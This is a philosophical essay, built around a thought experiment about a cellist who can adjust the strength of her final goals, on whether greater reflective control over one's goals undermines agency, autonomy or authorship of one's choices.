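# Does Greater Reflective Control over One's Goals Undermine Agency?

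## What is reflective control over one's goals, and what is the worry about it?

Reflective control over one's goals is the ability to notice what one is pursuing, assess it, and change it in light of that assessment. People have this ability to a modest degree. Someone may realise that for years she has been working for her father's approval, decide that it is not worth the trouble, and slowly learn to want it less. Philosophers of action, who study the difference between doing something and having it happen to one, have long asked what such reflection contributes to making a choice a person's own. The question also arises for augmented reasoners, which are humans or artificial agents that could revise their goals far more thoroughly than anyone can now, for example through enhancement or self-modification. There are several philosophical arguments that their choices would be less their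 own than those of people today, although one might expect the opposite.

### Mara and the panel

Suppose Mara, a cellist who teaches for a living, owns a device with a slider for each of her final goals, the things she pursues for their own sake. Each slider sets the goal's strength, which is how much it counts when it competes with her other goals, from 0 to 10. She does not care at all about a goal set to 0, and a goal set to 10 outweighs nearly everything else. Today playing the cello well is at 8, her brother's happiness is at 9, and the admiration of her colleagues is at 7. A change takes effect at once, and she can reverse it if she still wants to.

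Her instrumental goals, which she pursues as means to something else, have no sliders and don't need them. She practises scales because she wants to play well. If she took the cello down to 0, she would lose her reason to practise scales, unless they served some other goal too. People revise instrumental goals all the time, and this isn't puzzling, because they can check whether the means still serves the goal behind it. A final goal has no further purpose to check it against, so the difficulty begins with final goals.

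Using the panel might affect Mara's agency, autonomy or authorship, which people do not clearly distinguish in ordinary speech. Agency is the capacity to act for reasons and in pursuit of goals. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes as the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On that conception, to act is to do something intentionally, or something that derives from what one does intentionally, and doing a thing intentionally is closely tied to doing it for a reason. Mara meets this requirement easily, exercising as much agency when she flatters a colleague she despises as when she practises. Agency also comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that make it up, including representing one's surroundings, having goals, planning and learning from feedback,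 and on their view even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has a little agency. They give each agent a profile across the seven capacities instead of a single score, so the panel could raise Mara's agency in one respect and lower it in another.

Autonomy means governing oneself by acting on goals and principles that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares a person who lacks it to a political leader who holds office while others make the decisions. Addiction and brainwashing are the usual examples of lacking autonomy. An addict who takes a drug she would rather resist acts for a reason but does not govern herself.

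Engineers often mean something weaker by "autonomy" than philosophers do. Totschnig (2020) points out in *Fully Autonomous AI* that in robotics, a machine is autonomous if it pursues a fixed goal without human guidance, whereas philosophers usually mean the capacity to decide one's own goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, instead defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, even if somebody else chose all of them.

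An agent could be autonomous by that last definition without having helped form its own goals. It would then lack authorship of them, which is the relation in which a choice or goal comes from the agent and does not merely occur in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace a related idea to Aristotle, who characterised behaviour as movement with its origin in the agent. If a medicine gave Mara a craving for applause as a side effect, the craving would merely occur in her, whereas her decision to leave an orchestra and teach, after a winter of thinking about it, came from her.

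Philosophers disagree about whether self-government requires authorship. On the accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coherentist, a person governs herself when her motives fit her own point of view on them, regardless of how she came to hold it. On other accounts, that history matters, so an upbringing that deprived someone of the ability to question her attitudes would count against her autonomy even if she were content with the result.

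### Degrees of control

Reflective control comes in degrees, and the worry does not apply equally to all of them. The weakest is noticing a goal, as when Mara learns from the panel or a candid friend that admiration matters to her more than she thought. A stronger form is judging a goal, where she asks whether it deserves its weight given what else she wants and believes. Stronger still is influencing a goal slowly through habit, therapy or training. Mara might stop reading reviews, avoid colleagues who compare successes, and see a therapist, and after two years praise might or might not move her less. The strongest is rewriting a goal at once, as Mara would by moving the slider from 7 to 2.

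Humans can notice, judge and slowly influence their goals, but only imperfectly. Reflection on one's own motives is often mere rationalisation or self-deception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes, so people can be wrong even about what their goals are. They also cannot rewrite their goals. When the legal scholar John Danaher surveyed the field in 2013 for *Hyperagency and the Good Life*, he found that enhancement technology gave nobody easy, reliable and comprehensive control over their inner states, and it still does not.

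An enhanced human could also rewrite their goals, and might see more accurately what those goals are. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers a future in which human nature has become fully malleable, and *a solved world*, a review of the book in Arena Magazine, describes people who change their emotions and desires "with a mere thought". Mara's panel is more limited because it acts only on her final goals, not on her beliefs, moods or abilities.

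An agent that can edit its own code cannot necessarily edit its final goals. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes an agent that improves its own skills under five layers of goals. The top layer, a safety constitution, is immutable. The agent may set itself limited and reversible subgoals, but it needs its owner's approval to change its founding mission. It could therefore rewrite much of itself and still be unable to change its final goals on its own. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, includes a self-modification function that reconfigures the policies the agent uses to evaluate its options, as well as the structure of all its other functions. Only an agent of this second kind would have something like Mara's panel. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, the humans who operate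 AI systems specify most of the systems' goals and leave them to form sub-goals and plans, whereas people also modify their own end goals.

Setting one's own goals is also different from having reflective control over them. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) ranks AI systems on five levels of goal formation, from carrying out the task in the prompt to defining their own core purpose. A system could reach the top level by defining its purpose once, even if it could not inspect or revise that purpose afterwards. Mara, by contrast, can revise all her goals, though she may not have originally chosen any of them.

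### The worry as an argument

A thought experiment in the philosopher David Owens's article "Disenchantment" (2007) closely resembles the panel. As Danaher retells it, a customer enters the Pharmacy of the Future because he irrationally believes that his partner is cheating on him. The pharmacist offers Credon, a drug that would strengthen his trust. She then mentions Libermine, which would leave his belief as it is but stop him minding infidelity, and Solox, which would reduce his need for emotional dependence and make him prefer a string of casual relationships. Any of the three would end his distress, but each would change something different about him, and Owens thinks the customer now has more options than grounds for choosing among them. In a passage that The Hook's *Tough question* quotes, Owens writes that once people are free to pick any character for themselves, their present needs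 and concerns will "lose their authority as grounds" for deciding anything.

Danaher finds two complaints mixed together here. One is psychological: so many options would leave people confused about what they want. He thinks this implausible, because a customer who came in wanting to keep his relationship would simply ignore Solox, just as someone with no taste for chocolate milk would not be thrown into doubt by a drug that induced a craving for it. That is a guess about how people would react, as Danaher admits, but a reasonable one. The other complaint is about what a decision needs. If every part of a person's character is adjustable, nothing stays fixed for her to decide by, however clear-headed she is. Applied to Mara, it runs as follows:

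1. A choice is Mara's own only if it comes from goals that are her own.
2. A choice can come from a goal only if she takes that goal as given while she makes the choice.
3. At the panel every one of her final goals is itself open to choice, so she can take none of them as given.
4. Therefore a choice that she makes at the panel comes from no goal of her own, and is not her own.

Suppose she is thinking of lowering her wish for admiration because it makes her a worse sister. That reason matters to her because her slider for her brother's happiness is set at 9, and she could move it to 3. If she asks why she should leave it at 9, she thinks of how he needs her, but that too moves her only because the slider is at 9. Her ordinary choices next week will come from the goals she sets today, so if those goals are not her own, next week's choices won't be either.

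The step most open to challenge is from "she could change this goal" to "she cannot take it as given". Every slider can be movable without all of them moving, and much of the later dispute is over whether this difference matters. Owens does not object to every kind of self-alteration. In an earlier blog post, *Is human enhancement disenchanting? (Part Two)* (2013), Danaher notes that Owens seems untroubled by people who work on their desires to overcome weakness of will or change a habit, and asks why a better tool for the same job should be any worse. Owens therefore needs a difference in kind between slow influence and rewriting. One possible difference is that at the panel, Mara's other goals stay fixed only if she lets them. When she spends two years weaning herself off praise, most of them stay fixed whether she likes it or not, and she has them to guide her.

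### What Mara might lose

People who accept some version of this argument draw different conclusions from it, and often switch between them without saying so. The first is that the augmented reasoner acts less. Mara might stand at the panel for a week because she can't find a reason to touch any slider, or she might set everything to 0 and stay in bed. The second is that she governs herself less. She might set admiration to 10 on Monday after a compliment and to 1 on Tuesday after a snub, and pursue each day's goals with energy and skill. She would do as much as before, but her goals would change with her passing moods. The third is that she is less the author of her goals. Mara could deliberate carefully, raise her concern for her pupils from 4 to 8, approve of the result and live by it for thirty years, and one could still ask whether she came to care about them or only installed the concern.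 Someone else would reply that a goal she made herself is as much her own as any goal could be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a dispute that bears on how far apart these conclusions are. J. David Velleman argued that when a person disowns the motives that cause her action, she takes no part in it. Alfred Mele answered that she does take part, though in a defective way. Mele's description fits the erratic Mara better, because she is the one fishing for compliments on Monday afternoon. If that is right, an agent can lose a good deal of self-government without acting any less.

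The conclusion of the numbered argument is strictly about authorship. It implies a loss of autonomy only if we add that nobody governs herself by goals she did not author, which coherentists deny. It implies a loss of agency only if we add that a choice that is not one's own is not properly an action, which Mele's reply gives a reason to doubt.

### Complaints of a different kind

Two other objections to enhancement are easy to confuse with this one. One is that somebody else might impose the change. If Mara's employer had installed the panel, or moved the sliders at night, the obvious complaint would be interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides self-rule into independence from manipulation by others and the capacity to rule oneself. Mara bought the panel freely and nobody else can operate it, so only her capacity to rule herself is in question.

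The other objection is that the enhanced person would no longer be the same person. More's *Hyperagency as a Core Attraction and Repellant for Transhumanism* describes a fear that personal identity will come "unglued" under hyperagency, a state in which one can control almost every part of one's own agency, including desires and moods. If a large enough adjustment replaced Mara with somebody new, the question would be whether she survives rather than how well she chooses. We will assume that she survives with her memories and history intact. Whether she would be happier is a separate question. Gordon's *Cognitive enhancement, hyperagency, and responsibility explosion* (2024) examines the charge that too much control would harm people's well-being by multiplying their responsibilities, but a person with too many responsibilities may still be the author of everything she does.

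Even if Mara consented to the panel and survives its use, four arguments that it undermines her agency remain. The first is that an agent who can revise every goal has no basis left for choosing a revision. The second is that a will needs limits it cannot remove, because without them it has no definite character for a choice to express. The third is that setting a goal's strength is a way of managing oneself, which is no substitute for deciding that something is worth pursuing. The fourth is that someone who can switch off any goal cannot make a lasting commitment, since she can always remove her reason for keeping it.

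## Why expect more reflective control to make choices more one's own?

All four arguments go against the natural thought that Mara's choices would be more her own if she could decide what to want. The best-known defence of that thought draws on a theory the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1971. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but philosophers widely apply his views to autonomy too, as Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu note in *Autonomy and Enhancement* (2013).

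### Wanting to want

A first-order desire is a desire to do something. For example, Mara wants to play a showy concerto at the school concert because it will impress her colleagues. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as Mara's wish that she cared less about impressing them. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act their "will". A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

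People can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor who treats addicts thinks he would help them better if he knew what craving felt like. He wants to desire the drug, but he doesn't want that desire to lead him to take it.

Frankfurt calls a creature without any second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and an adult could be one too. Such an adult might reason well about how to get what he wants without caring which of his desires prevails. In an essay on Frankfurt, Greenspan gives the example of her cat Rambo, who sometimes comes when she calls and sometimes only moves his tail. She accepts that he decides, and even that he has reasons, such as wanting to be stroked or fearing for his claws, but she doubts that he ever wants to be an aloof sort of cat.

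Frankfurt then compares three addicts, all of whom take the drug. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should move him. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to move him. His craving moves him instead, so he doesn't have the will he wants. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to get it back if it faded. Frankfurt doesn't call this man's will free, a point Greenspan thinks readers often miss. The craving would have driven him to the drug even if he had hated it, so he has the will he wants only by luck.

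Frankfurt models freedom of the will on freedom of action, in a passage that Sider quotes in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. Freedom of action is roughly the freedom to do what one wants to do, and freedom of the will is the freedom to have the will one wants.

The panel seems to offer this. Mara would rather act for her pupils' sake, but her wish for admiration outweighs her concern for them, so she chooses the showy concerto over a simpler piece that would teach them more. In this respect she resembles the unwilling addict. With the panel, she can put her pupils above admiration without deleting her wish for it. As Greenspan reads Frankfurt, a smoker who still craves cigarettes can have a free will about smoking, provided that she acts on her wish not to smoke.

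The panel would matter even for the goals that Mara leaves alone. The slider for her brother's happiness is at 9, and she is glad that it is. Without the panel, she resembles the willing addict, because she would care about him just as much even if she wished she didn't. Once she has the panel, the slider stays at 9 because she is content with it. So on Frankfurt's theory, she seems to gain freedom with respect to every final goal she has as soon as she gets the panel, before she moves any slider.

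In *Architects of Our Own Experience*, Evans (2024) starts from a theory that the brain predicts its own inputs, and concludes that freedom is most fully developed when people deliberately modify their own minds. According to the survey of the debate in *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that if being authentic means creating oneself according to one's values rather than discovering an existing true self, then enhancement can help people be more authentic.

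### Which desires speak for the agent?

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a second-order desire should have any special standing, given that it is only another desire and a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires too. Mara wishes she cared less about admiration. She may have that wish because a teacher at her conservatoire sneered at showy players, and she may also want to be free of the teacher's influence, which would be a third-order desire. If the third-order desire determines whether the second-order one is hers, something else must determine whether the third-order desire is hers, and so on without end. If she stops at the second order, she needs a reason for stopping there.

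The objection is serious for anyone who hopes the panel will set Mara free, because a second-order desire leads her to move a slider. If that desire merely occurs in her, the panel has let one part of her control the others, and it isn't obvious that she herself has gained anything.

Watson's own proposal was to identify the agent with her values. A person's values are what she would count, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a "good, fulfilling, and defensible life". Her motives are whatever moves her to act, and the two can differ in kind as well as in strength. Watson describes a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. However strong the urge, the player sees no value at all in acting on it. On this account, people are free to the extent that what they value moves them to act.

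Watson added that people who deliberate usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. Mara would therefore begin by asking whether impressing her colleagues is worth as much as teaching her pupils something, and only then use the panel to bring her motives into line with the answer. Used this way, the panel corrects motives that lag behind her values, and it is hard to see how that could make her less free. But this assumes that her values stay the same while she moves the sliders. Her judgement that teaching matters more than applause has no slider of its own, but it would be surprising if it lasted long after she set teaching to 0 and applause to 10.

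Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, replies that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values. If somebody sincerely believes that the good life consists of howling at the moon, others can still ask whether his values are rational, and Watson gives no criteria for deciding. But the howler's values might be foolish and still be his own, so this objection sets too high a standard for authorship. A weaker version is harder to answer, because Mara may have absorbed a value from the same teacher who gave her the second-order desire, and calling it a value doesn't explain why it should be any more hers than the desire is.

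Frankfurt thought that the regress could stop without stopping arbitrarily. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could in principle keep checking her result forever, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop once she is satisfied that the answer is right. Similarly, a person who commits herself decisively to a desire, or "wholeheartedly" as he later put it, has settled the question at every higher order at once. In still later work he wrote of satisfaction with a desire, which he understood as the absence of any restlessness or wish to change things. Because satisfaction in this sense is not a further attitude, it doesn't need an endorsement of its own.

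This works well enough in an ordinary case. Mara asks herself whether she really wants to care less about admiration, considers her old teacher's influence, decides he was right even if he was unpleasant about it, and finds no reason to reconsider. Demanding a fourth-order desire from her would be pedantic.

Someone may also be satisfied with a desire because of depression or ennui. Michael Bratman and J. David Velleman each raised this objection, as Killmister recounts in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*. Suppose that after a bad winter Mara looks at her slider for admiration and has no wish to move it, because she has no wish to do anything. She is satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, but nobody would say that she has committed herself to seeking admiration. Bratman and Velleman therefore also require her to treat the desire as giving her a reason to act, which she doesn't do.

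Another difficulty is that the panel makes satisfaction easy to produce. Mara is uneasy because she wants admiration and is ashamed of wanting it. She could end the unease by lowering her wish for admiration or by lowering whatever goal makes her ashamed, perhaps her wish to be a serious musician. She would be equally satisfied either way. Without the panel, her satisfaction would at least be some evidence of a settled character, because she couldn't bring it about at will. *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* discusses a similar worry about a woman called Kelly, who endorses the new self her enhancement has given her. The worry is greater if somebody else arranges the endorsement, as in manipulation. Frankfurt later came to believe that a will needs limits it cannot simply adjust, so his 1971 theory makes a better case for the panel than his later work does.

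### Does better reasoning mean more autonomy?

Schaefer and colleagues try to defend enhancement without first deciding between Frankfurt and Watson. They look for something that the main accounts of autonomy have in common, and settle on reasoning ability. They name three abilities: deductive or logical competence, comprehension (which includes avoiding false beliefs) and critical analysis. A person can apply these to evidence and other people's arguments, or to her own reasons and values. If every main account treats these abilities as contributing to autonomy, then improving them, as cognitive enhancement can, should generally improve autonomy.

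On Frankfurt's account of autonomy, an unwilling addict needs some logical ability to recognise that her craving conflicts with her wish to stop. She also needs comprehension to see that the wish matters more, and critical analysis to choose a strategy for resolving the conflict. Other philosophers think autonomy consists in following a unified plan of life, and a person needs the same abilities to draw up the plan and see what it implies. Others stress competence, and on their view she needs these abilities to understand her options and weigh the consequences.

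The argument can also rest on cases instead of theories. Brainwashing, psychological manipulation, deception and lack of self-awareness all reduce autonomy by interfering with a person's reasoning. Even a simple mistake can reduce it somewhat. Schaefer and colleagues say that someone who moves to England because she likes sunshine and believes the climate is very pleasant is not really choosing England because it is best for her.

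Schaefer and colleagues' empirical evidence is thinner. They cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines when those around them did, and later studies in which more intelligent people conformed less. They knew of no similar studies on deception. A difference between more and less intelligent people also doesn't establish that raising one person's intelligence would make her more independent. They claim only that cognitive improvement will usually increase autonomy, and they discuss two exceptions. A person whose basic beliefs are false might use better reasoning to build a more elaborate false system. Another might deliberate so much that she never decides, though they answer that good reasoning includes knowing when more deliberation isn't worth the time.

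All this supports some forms of reflective control better than others. Better reasoning would help Mara notice and judge her goals, but she still couldn't rewrite them. The panel lets her rewrite them but doesn't make her any better at judging whether she should, so it would also let her carry out bad judgements faster.

Pömsl (2021), in *Autonomie und neue biomedizinische Technologien*, reprints a reply to Schaefer and colleagues that he wrote with Orsolya Friedrich in 2017. They doubted that drugs such as Ritalin and modafinil much improved the thinking of healthy, well-rested people, but granted that the philosophical argument doesn't depend on this. Their main objection is that Schaefer and colleagues take reasoning out of several theories and ignore its role in each, a mistake Pömsl and Friedrich call philosophical isolationism. On a Kantian account, for example, autonomy requires acting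 on principles that one could will for everyone, and becoming cleverer would not bring an egoist any closer to doing that.

Pömsl and Friedrich also argue that once a person can understand and weigh her options, reasoning ability stops being what matters most, and further intelligence may be "simply an unused surplus". The unwilling addict already knows that she wants to stop, but she lacks self-control. Many intelligent people can likewise explain what is wrong with their lives and still not change anything. Pömsl and Friedrich suspect that emotional insight, of the kind psychotherapy can provide, would often help such people more than further intellectual insight.

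This seems right about the addict, but it gives us no reason to be wary of the panel, which would supply what she lacks. The threshold is also less plausible for self-knowledge. Mara is competent to run her own life, but she could still use more insight into her motives, since she had underestimated how much admiration mattered to her until she saw the slider at 7.

Lewis, in *Autonomy and the limits of cognitive enhancement*, distinguishes having the capacity for autonomy from exercising or achieving it. He uses this distinction to separate the dimensions of autonomy that direct cognitive interventions can enhance from those they can't. It also corrects the earlier suggestion that Mara becomes free as soon as the panel arrives. She acquires a capacity that day, and she exercises it when she thinks about a goal and then changes or keeps it for a reason. If she puts the panel in a cupboard,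 her brother's happiness stays at 9 only because she never considered the matter, just as it did before. Schaefer and colleagues allow for this point, writing that those who stress that cognitive capacity isn't sufficient for autonomy may prefer to speak of enhancing the opportunity for it.

### The Woody Allen puzzle

Frankfurt, Bratman and Velleman all hold that a motive counts as the agent's own when she endorses it in the right way. Killmister's puzzle concerns people who endorse a motive in one way and reject it in another. She names it after the character Woody Allen plays in his films, who knows that his anxieties and desires are unjustified but takes them as reasons to live as he does. These feelings and his disapproval of them are both part of how he understands himself.

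Killmister's more ordinary example is Sally, who is afraid of flying and drives to her holiday even though she knows that planes are safer than cars. If she drives merely to spare herself distress, Bratman would say that she has not endorsed the fear as something worth acting on. But she may instead see the fear as part of who she is, and feel that she would be untrue to herself if she ignored it. She then treats the fear as a reason while still thinking it unreasonable. On Bratman's and Velleman's theories, this would make her fully autonomous, because she acts on what she takes to be a reason. Theories on which autonomy depends on whether she is alienated from her motive might imply that she is not autonomous at all. Killmister thinks that neither conclusion reflects Sally's ambivalence.

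Killmister proposes to measure autonomy along several dimensions. One, Self-Definition, depends on whether the agent finds her own motives reasonable. A motive passes this weak test unless she judges it irrational, unfitting, immoral or otherwise wrong by her own standards. Another, Internal Self-Realisation, depends on whether her intentions follow what she takes herself to have reason to do. A third covers whether she then does what she intends. Sally does badly on Self-Definition and well on Internal Self-Realisation. Killmister can also distinguish two unwilling addicts whom Frankfurt would treat alike. One finds the craving reasonable enough, since the drug is pleasant, but thinks her health matters far more. The other, whom Killmister calls "doubly unwilling", rejects the craving as a reason to take the drug and also thinks it unreasonable.

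Suppose someone like this had a panel. Killmister mentions people who sabotage their own careers or relationships for the sake of it. Self-sabotage is a final goal for them, so it would have a slider. A man might have his at 6 and think the goal absurd, but also the truest thing about him. On Killmister's account, setting it to 0 would improve his Self-Definition, because he would no longer have a motive that fails his own standards. She counts having such motives and failing to get rid of them as a failure of self-government. Yet he would have removed something he recognised as himself, and he might then act for entirely sensible goals that felt like somebody else's.

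If that would be a loss of authorship, a motive can be a person's own even if she doesn't find it reasonable. Mara would then be unwise to lower every goal on the panel that she couldn't justify. The puzzle doesn't show that endorsement is irrelevant, however, since the man still treats his urge as a reason to act. It also doesn't count against having the panel, because he can leave the slider at 6. The panel arguably makes the urge more his own, because it now persists by his choice, whereas before it persisted whatever he thought of it.

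Such people may also be making an excuse when they think they have found themselves. Greenspan, who smoked for many years, remarks that coming to see herself as a smoker by temperament might have been a way of shirking responsibility, or of deceiving herself about the harm. The self-saboteur's belief that he is simply that kind of man deserves the same suspicion. He could be right, but his sense of recognition is poor evidence, because a convenient story about one's character can feel just as true as an accurate one.

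Mara has a milder version of the problem. She thinks wanting admiration is childish, but she also sees herself as a bit of a show-off and suspects that her best playing depends on it. She could set the slider to 2 for a month and see whether she missed her old self. But with the slider at 2, she might not care enough about showing off to miss it.

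## If every goal can be revised, what does the revising?

If Mara goes through with the month's trial, she will have to judge it by the goals it leaves her with. Whenever she revises a goal, she has to rely on something else in her to decide which way to move the slider, usually another goal with a slider of its own. The philosopher Galen Strawson has argued that this dependence has no satisfactory starting point, for Mara or anyone else.

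### The Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls this the Basic Argument. It concerns "ultimate" moral responsibility, which he explains through the story of heaven and hell. If people have it, then it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal punishment or reward could be just. Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is, mentally speaking.
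2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in certain mental respects.
3. To be ultimately responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and brought it about.
4. She can't make a reasoned choice about how to be unless she already has some preferences, values or ideals to choose by. Call these P1.
5. She must then be ultimately responsible for having P1, so she must have chosen P1 as well.
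6. To choose P1 she needed some earlier principles, P2, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what she does.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. He imagines someone deliberately trying to change her character, and asks why she goes about it in that particular way. He answers that it must be because of how she already is. She may be that way partly because of earlier efforts to change herself, but eventually we reach her first effort, which she made because of heredity, upbringing or chance.

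The panel could keep a log of Mara's changes. After ten years she might have set every number on the panel herself, and she might feel that she had finally made herself. But when she made the first change in the log, her genes, her parents and her conservatoire had set the sliders, and she made that change rather than another because of those settings.

Mara might object that she is the person standing at the panel, not any of the sliders. Strawson considers such a self, which surveys a person's desires and decides independently of them. He replies that this self also decides as it does because of the way it is, so Mara would need to have made it too. Strawson also discusses Robert Kane's view that people make themselves through difficult choices whose outcome nothing settles in advance. He answers that if nothing settled the outcome, a person who chose well was merely lucky.

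Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Ultimate Source*, agrees that nobody could write herself from nothing. He imagines a woman called Jane who travels back in time, builds herself out of atoms and arranges her own childhood. Even Jane would be influenced by the life she was arranging. But Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to want such control. People notice that they could override any one of their motives, and conclude that something beyond all their motives must be in charge. He compares this to confusing a hand with its fingers. On his view, a person's will is all her motives together with the way they combine. The panel makes this mistake tempting because Mara can override whichever slider she is looking at, so none of them seems to be her.

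### Does the panel make the problem worse?

The panel mostly makes the problem easier to see. Without it, Mara's existing character determines both how she tries to change and how far she succeeds. Two people who equally want to be more patient may get very different results because one happens to have more self-discipline. The panel removes most of character's influence on success, so in that respect Mara owes less to luck than people do now.

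It could also make her first settings matter more. Someone who changes slowly goes through many moods and circumstances before she has changed much, and a passing enthusiasm usually fades before it does any harm. If Mara first opens the panel on a bad afternoon, she could rewrite all her goals by evening, and every later revision would start from there. This is a reason for her to go slowly, but Strawson's argument would apply just as much if she did.

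The Basic Argument applies to everyone, so it can't show that more control makes a person less the author of her goals. If it succeeds, nobody has ultimate responsibility, with or without a panel, and we can only compare people's authorship in some weaker sense. Many philosophers also reject the second step. Compatibilists think that a person can be responsible for what she does even if she had no say in what made her the way she is, provided that compulsion, threats and the like don't cause her to do it. Strawson replies that this is not the responsibility most people believe in. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, answers that parts of common sense support the demand for self-creation and other parts contradict it. He seems to be right, since people praise a woman for her kindness even when they know she was brought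 up to be kind.

The Basic Argument also differs from the worry about the panel, which is that a choice made there comes from no goal at all, because every goal is open to revision. Strawson argues that the choice always comes from some earlier goal, and the problem is that Mara can't have chosen all the earlier ones. The two claims can't both be true of the same choice, but together they seem to leave her without a good option, since she must either rely on goals she never chose or choose without relying on any.

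### Choosing from nothing

Charles Taylor argued in a 1976 paper, "Responsibility for Self", that choosing without relying on any values is not a deeper kind of freedom. He was responding to Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of radical choice, that a person gives options their value by choosing between them. In Sartre's example, a young man must either stay with his sick mother or leave to join the resistance, and no existing value settles which he should do. Taylor replied that this is a dilemma "only because the claims themselves are not created by radical choice" (quoted in Middelkoop 2020, *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation*). If the young man had created the claims, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring that one of them no longer applied.

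Taylor's distinction between weak and strong evaluation underlies this. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates it with someone eating ice cream at the beach. He evaluates weakly when he picks vanilla over strawberry because he feels like it, and strongly when he sees a child drowning and drops the ice cream because a life is worth more. Taylor thinks the standards used in strong evaluation don't depend on what anyone happens to want.

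Mara can do something very like what Taylor thought the young man couldn't. Suppose an orchestra abroad offers her a post while her brother is ill. She could set her concern for his happiness to 0 and no longer feel torn. This doesn't rescue Sartre, because while she is deciding, her concern is still at 9. That gives her a strong reason not to lower it, and she didn't create that reason by choosing. If Taylor is right about strong evaluation, her brother's need would still matter after she stopped caring about it. Changing the setting would end the conflict without showing her which course was better.

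In *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, Klemick asks what it would be like to choose all of one's values, a power that Strawson shows to be impossible. A self with this power would have to make at least one choice without any value to guide it. Before that choice, it would be only a bare subject of experience, which Thomas Nagel called a "pure, featureless mental receptacle". Klemick doubts that such a self could choose anything. Even if it could, it would have no way to tell good choices from bad ones, so we lose nothing by lacking this power.

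This is a good reason for Mara not to set every goal to 0 and start afresh, because she would then have no reason to raise any of them. But the panel doesn't force her to choose from nothing. Her goals stay in force until she changes them, and even if she wants to change them all at once, she will use the old settings to choose the new ones. She would be choosing from nothing only if she disregarded every goal she could revise, and being able to revise a goal isn't much of a reason to disregard it.

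Taylor thought that people should be willing to question even their deepest evaluations. They have no definite yardstick for this, but they can rely on what he called "my deepest unstructured sense of what is important" and try to put it into words. Mara could do this at the panel, though the numbers might lead her to think she had already finished.

### One goal at a time

Mara can more simply avoid choosing from nothing by revising one goal at a time and judging each by the rest. She can ask whether admiration deserves its 7 while taking her brother, her pupils and the cello as given, then question the cello next week. This way she can review every goal, but never all at once. This answers the third step of the argument about the panel, which assumed that if she could revise every goal, she could take none of them as given. Strawson similarly observes that a character trait can strike a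 person as alien only against a background of other traits she identifies with.

People already revise themselves in roughly this way, though less neatly. Klemick asks readers how many of the things they care about most became important to them without their own actions contributing. He answers that none of his did, because he acted on what he cared about and those actions helped shape what he cared about. People who develop this way don't create themselves from nothing, but they do much more than passively acquire a character.

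Piecemeal revision is a problem because which goals survive can depend on the order in which they are reviewed. Suppose Mara has only three final goals: knowledge and friendship, each with a strength of 4, and renown, with a strength of 2. She reviews each in turn by adding up the strengths of the other goals that favour it and subtracting the strengths of those that oppose it. If the total is negative, she deletes the goal. Knowledge and friendship oppose each other because her planned studies and her friends would each take up all her evenings. Neither goal favours or opposes renown, or is favoured or opposed by it.

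If she reviews friendship before knowledge, knowledge contributes −4 and renown contributes 0, so she deletes friendship. When she comes to knowledge, only renown remains to judge it by, and the total is 0, so she keeps knowledge. If she reviews knowledge before friendship, she deletes knowledge by the same calculation and keeps friendship and renown. The three goals can come up in six orders. She keeps knowledge in the three where friendship comes up before it, and friendship in the other three.

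Her remaining goals supported each deletion. Each result is also stable, because on a second review she would delete neither surviving goal, and neither would give her a reason to bring back the one she lost. Yet whether she spends her evenings with her books or with her friends depends on the order in which she reviewed her goals. If the panel lists them alphabetically and she works down the list, she will lose friendship because of its place in the alphabet.

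This can happen even when knowledge and friendship differ in strength. Suppose knowledge is at 9 and friendship at 1. If Mara reviews knowledge first, the total is −1, and she deletes it even though she cares about it far more than friendship. This is because the goal under review doesn't count in its own favour. If it did, she would keep knowledge whichever goal she reviewed first, and if both were at 4, she would keep both. But then a strong craving could survive just because it was strong, which she wanted the review to prevent. She could instead assess all three goals before deleting any, but knowledge and friendship would then both fail, leaving her with only renown, the goal she cared about least.

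So Mara can endorse every step of a revision and be content with the result without being its author in any strong sense. Her goals explain why she gave up one of the two, but not why she gave up friendship. That depended on the order, which she may not have thought about.

Something similar happens to people without panels. Someone who moves away for work and loses touch with her friends may later find that she doesn't miss them, though she might have turned the job down if she had thought about them first. But people have more time to notice when their goals weaken slowly. If friendship had fallen only from 4 to 3 after the first month, instead of to 0, it would still have counted when Mara came to review knowledge.

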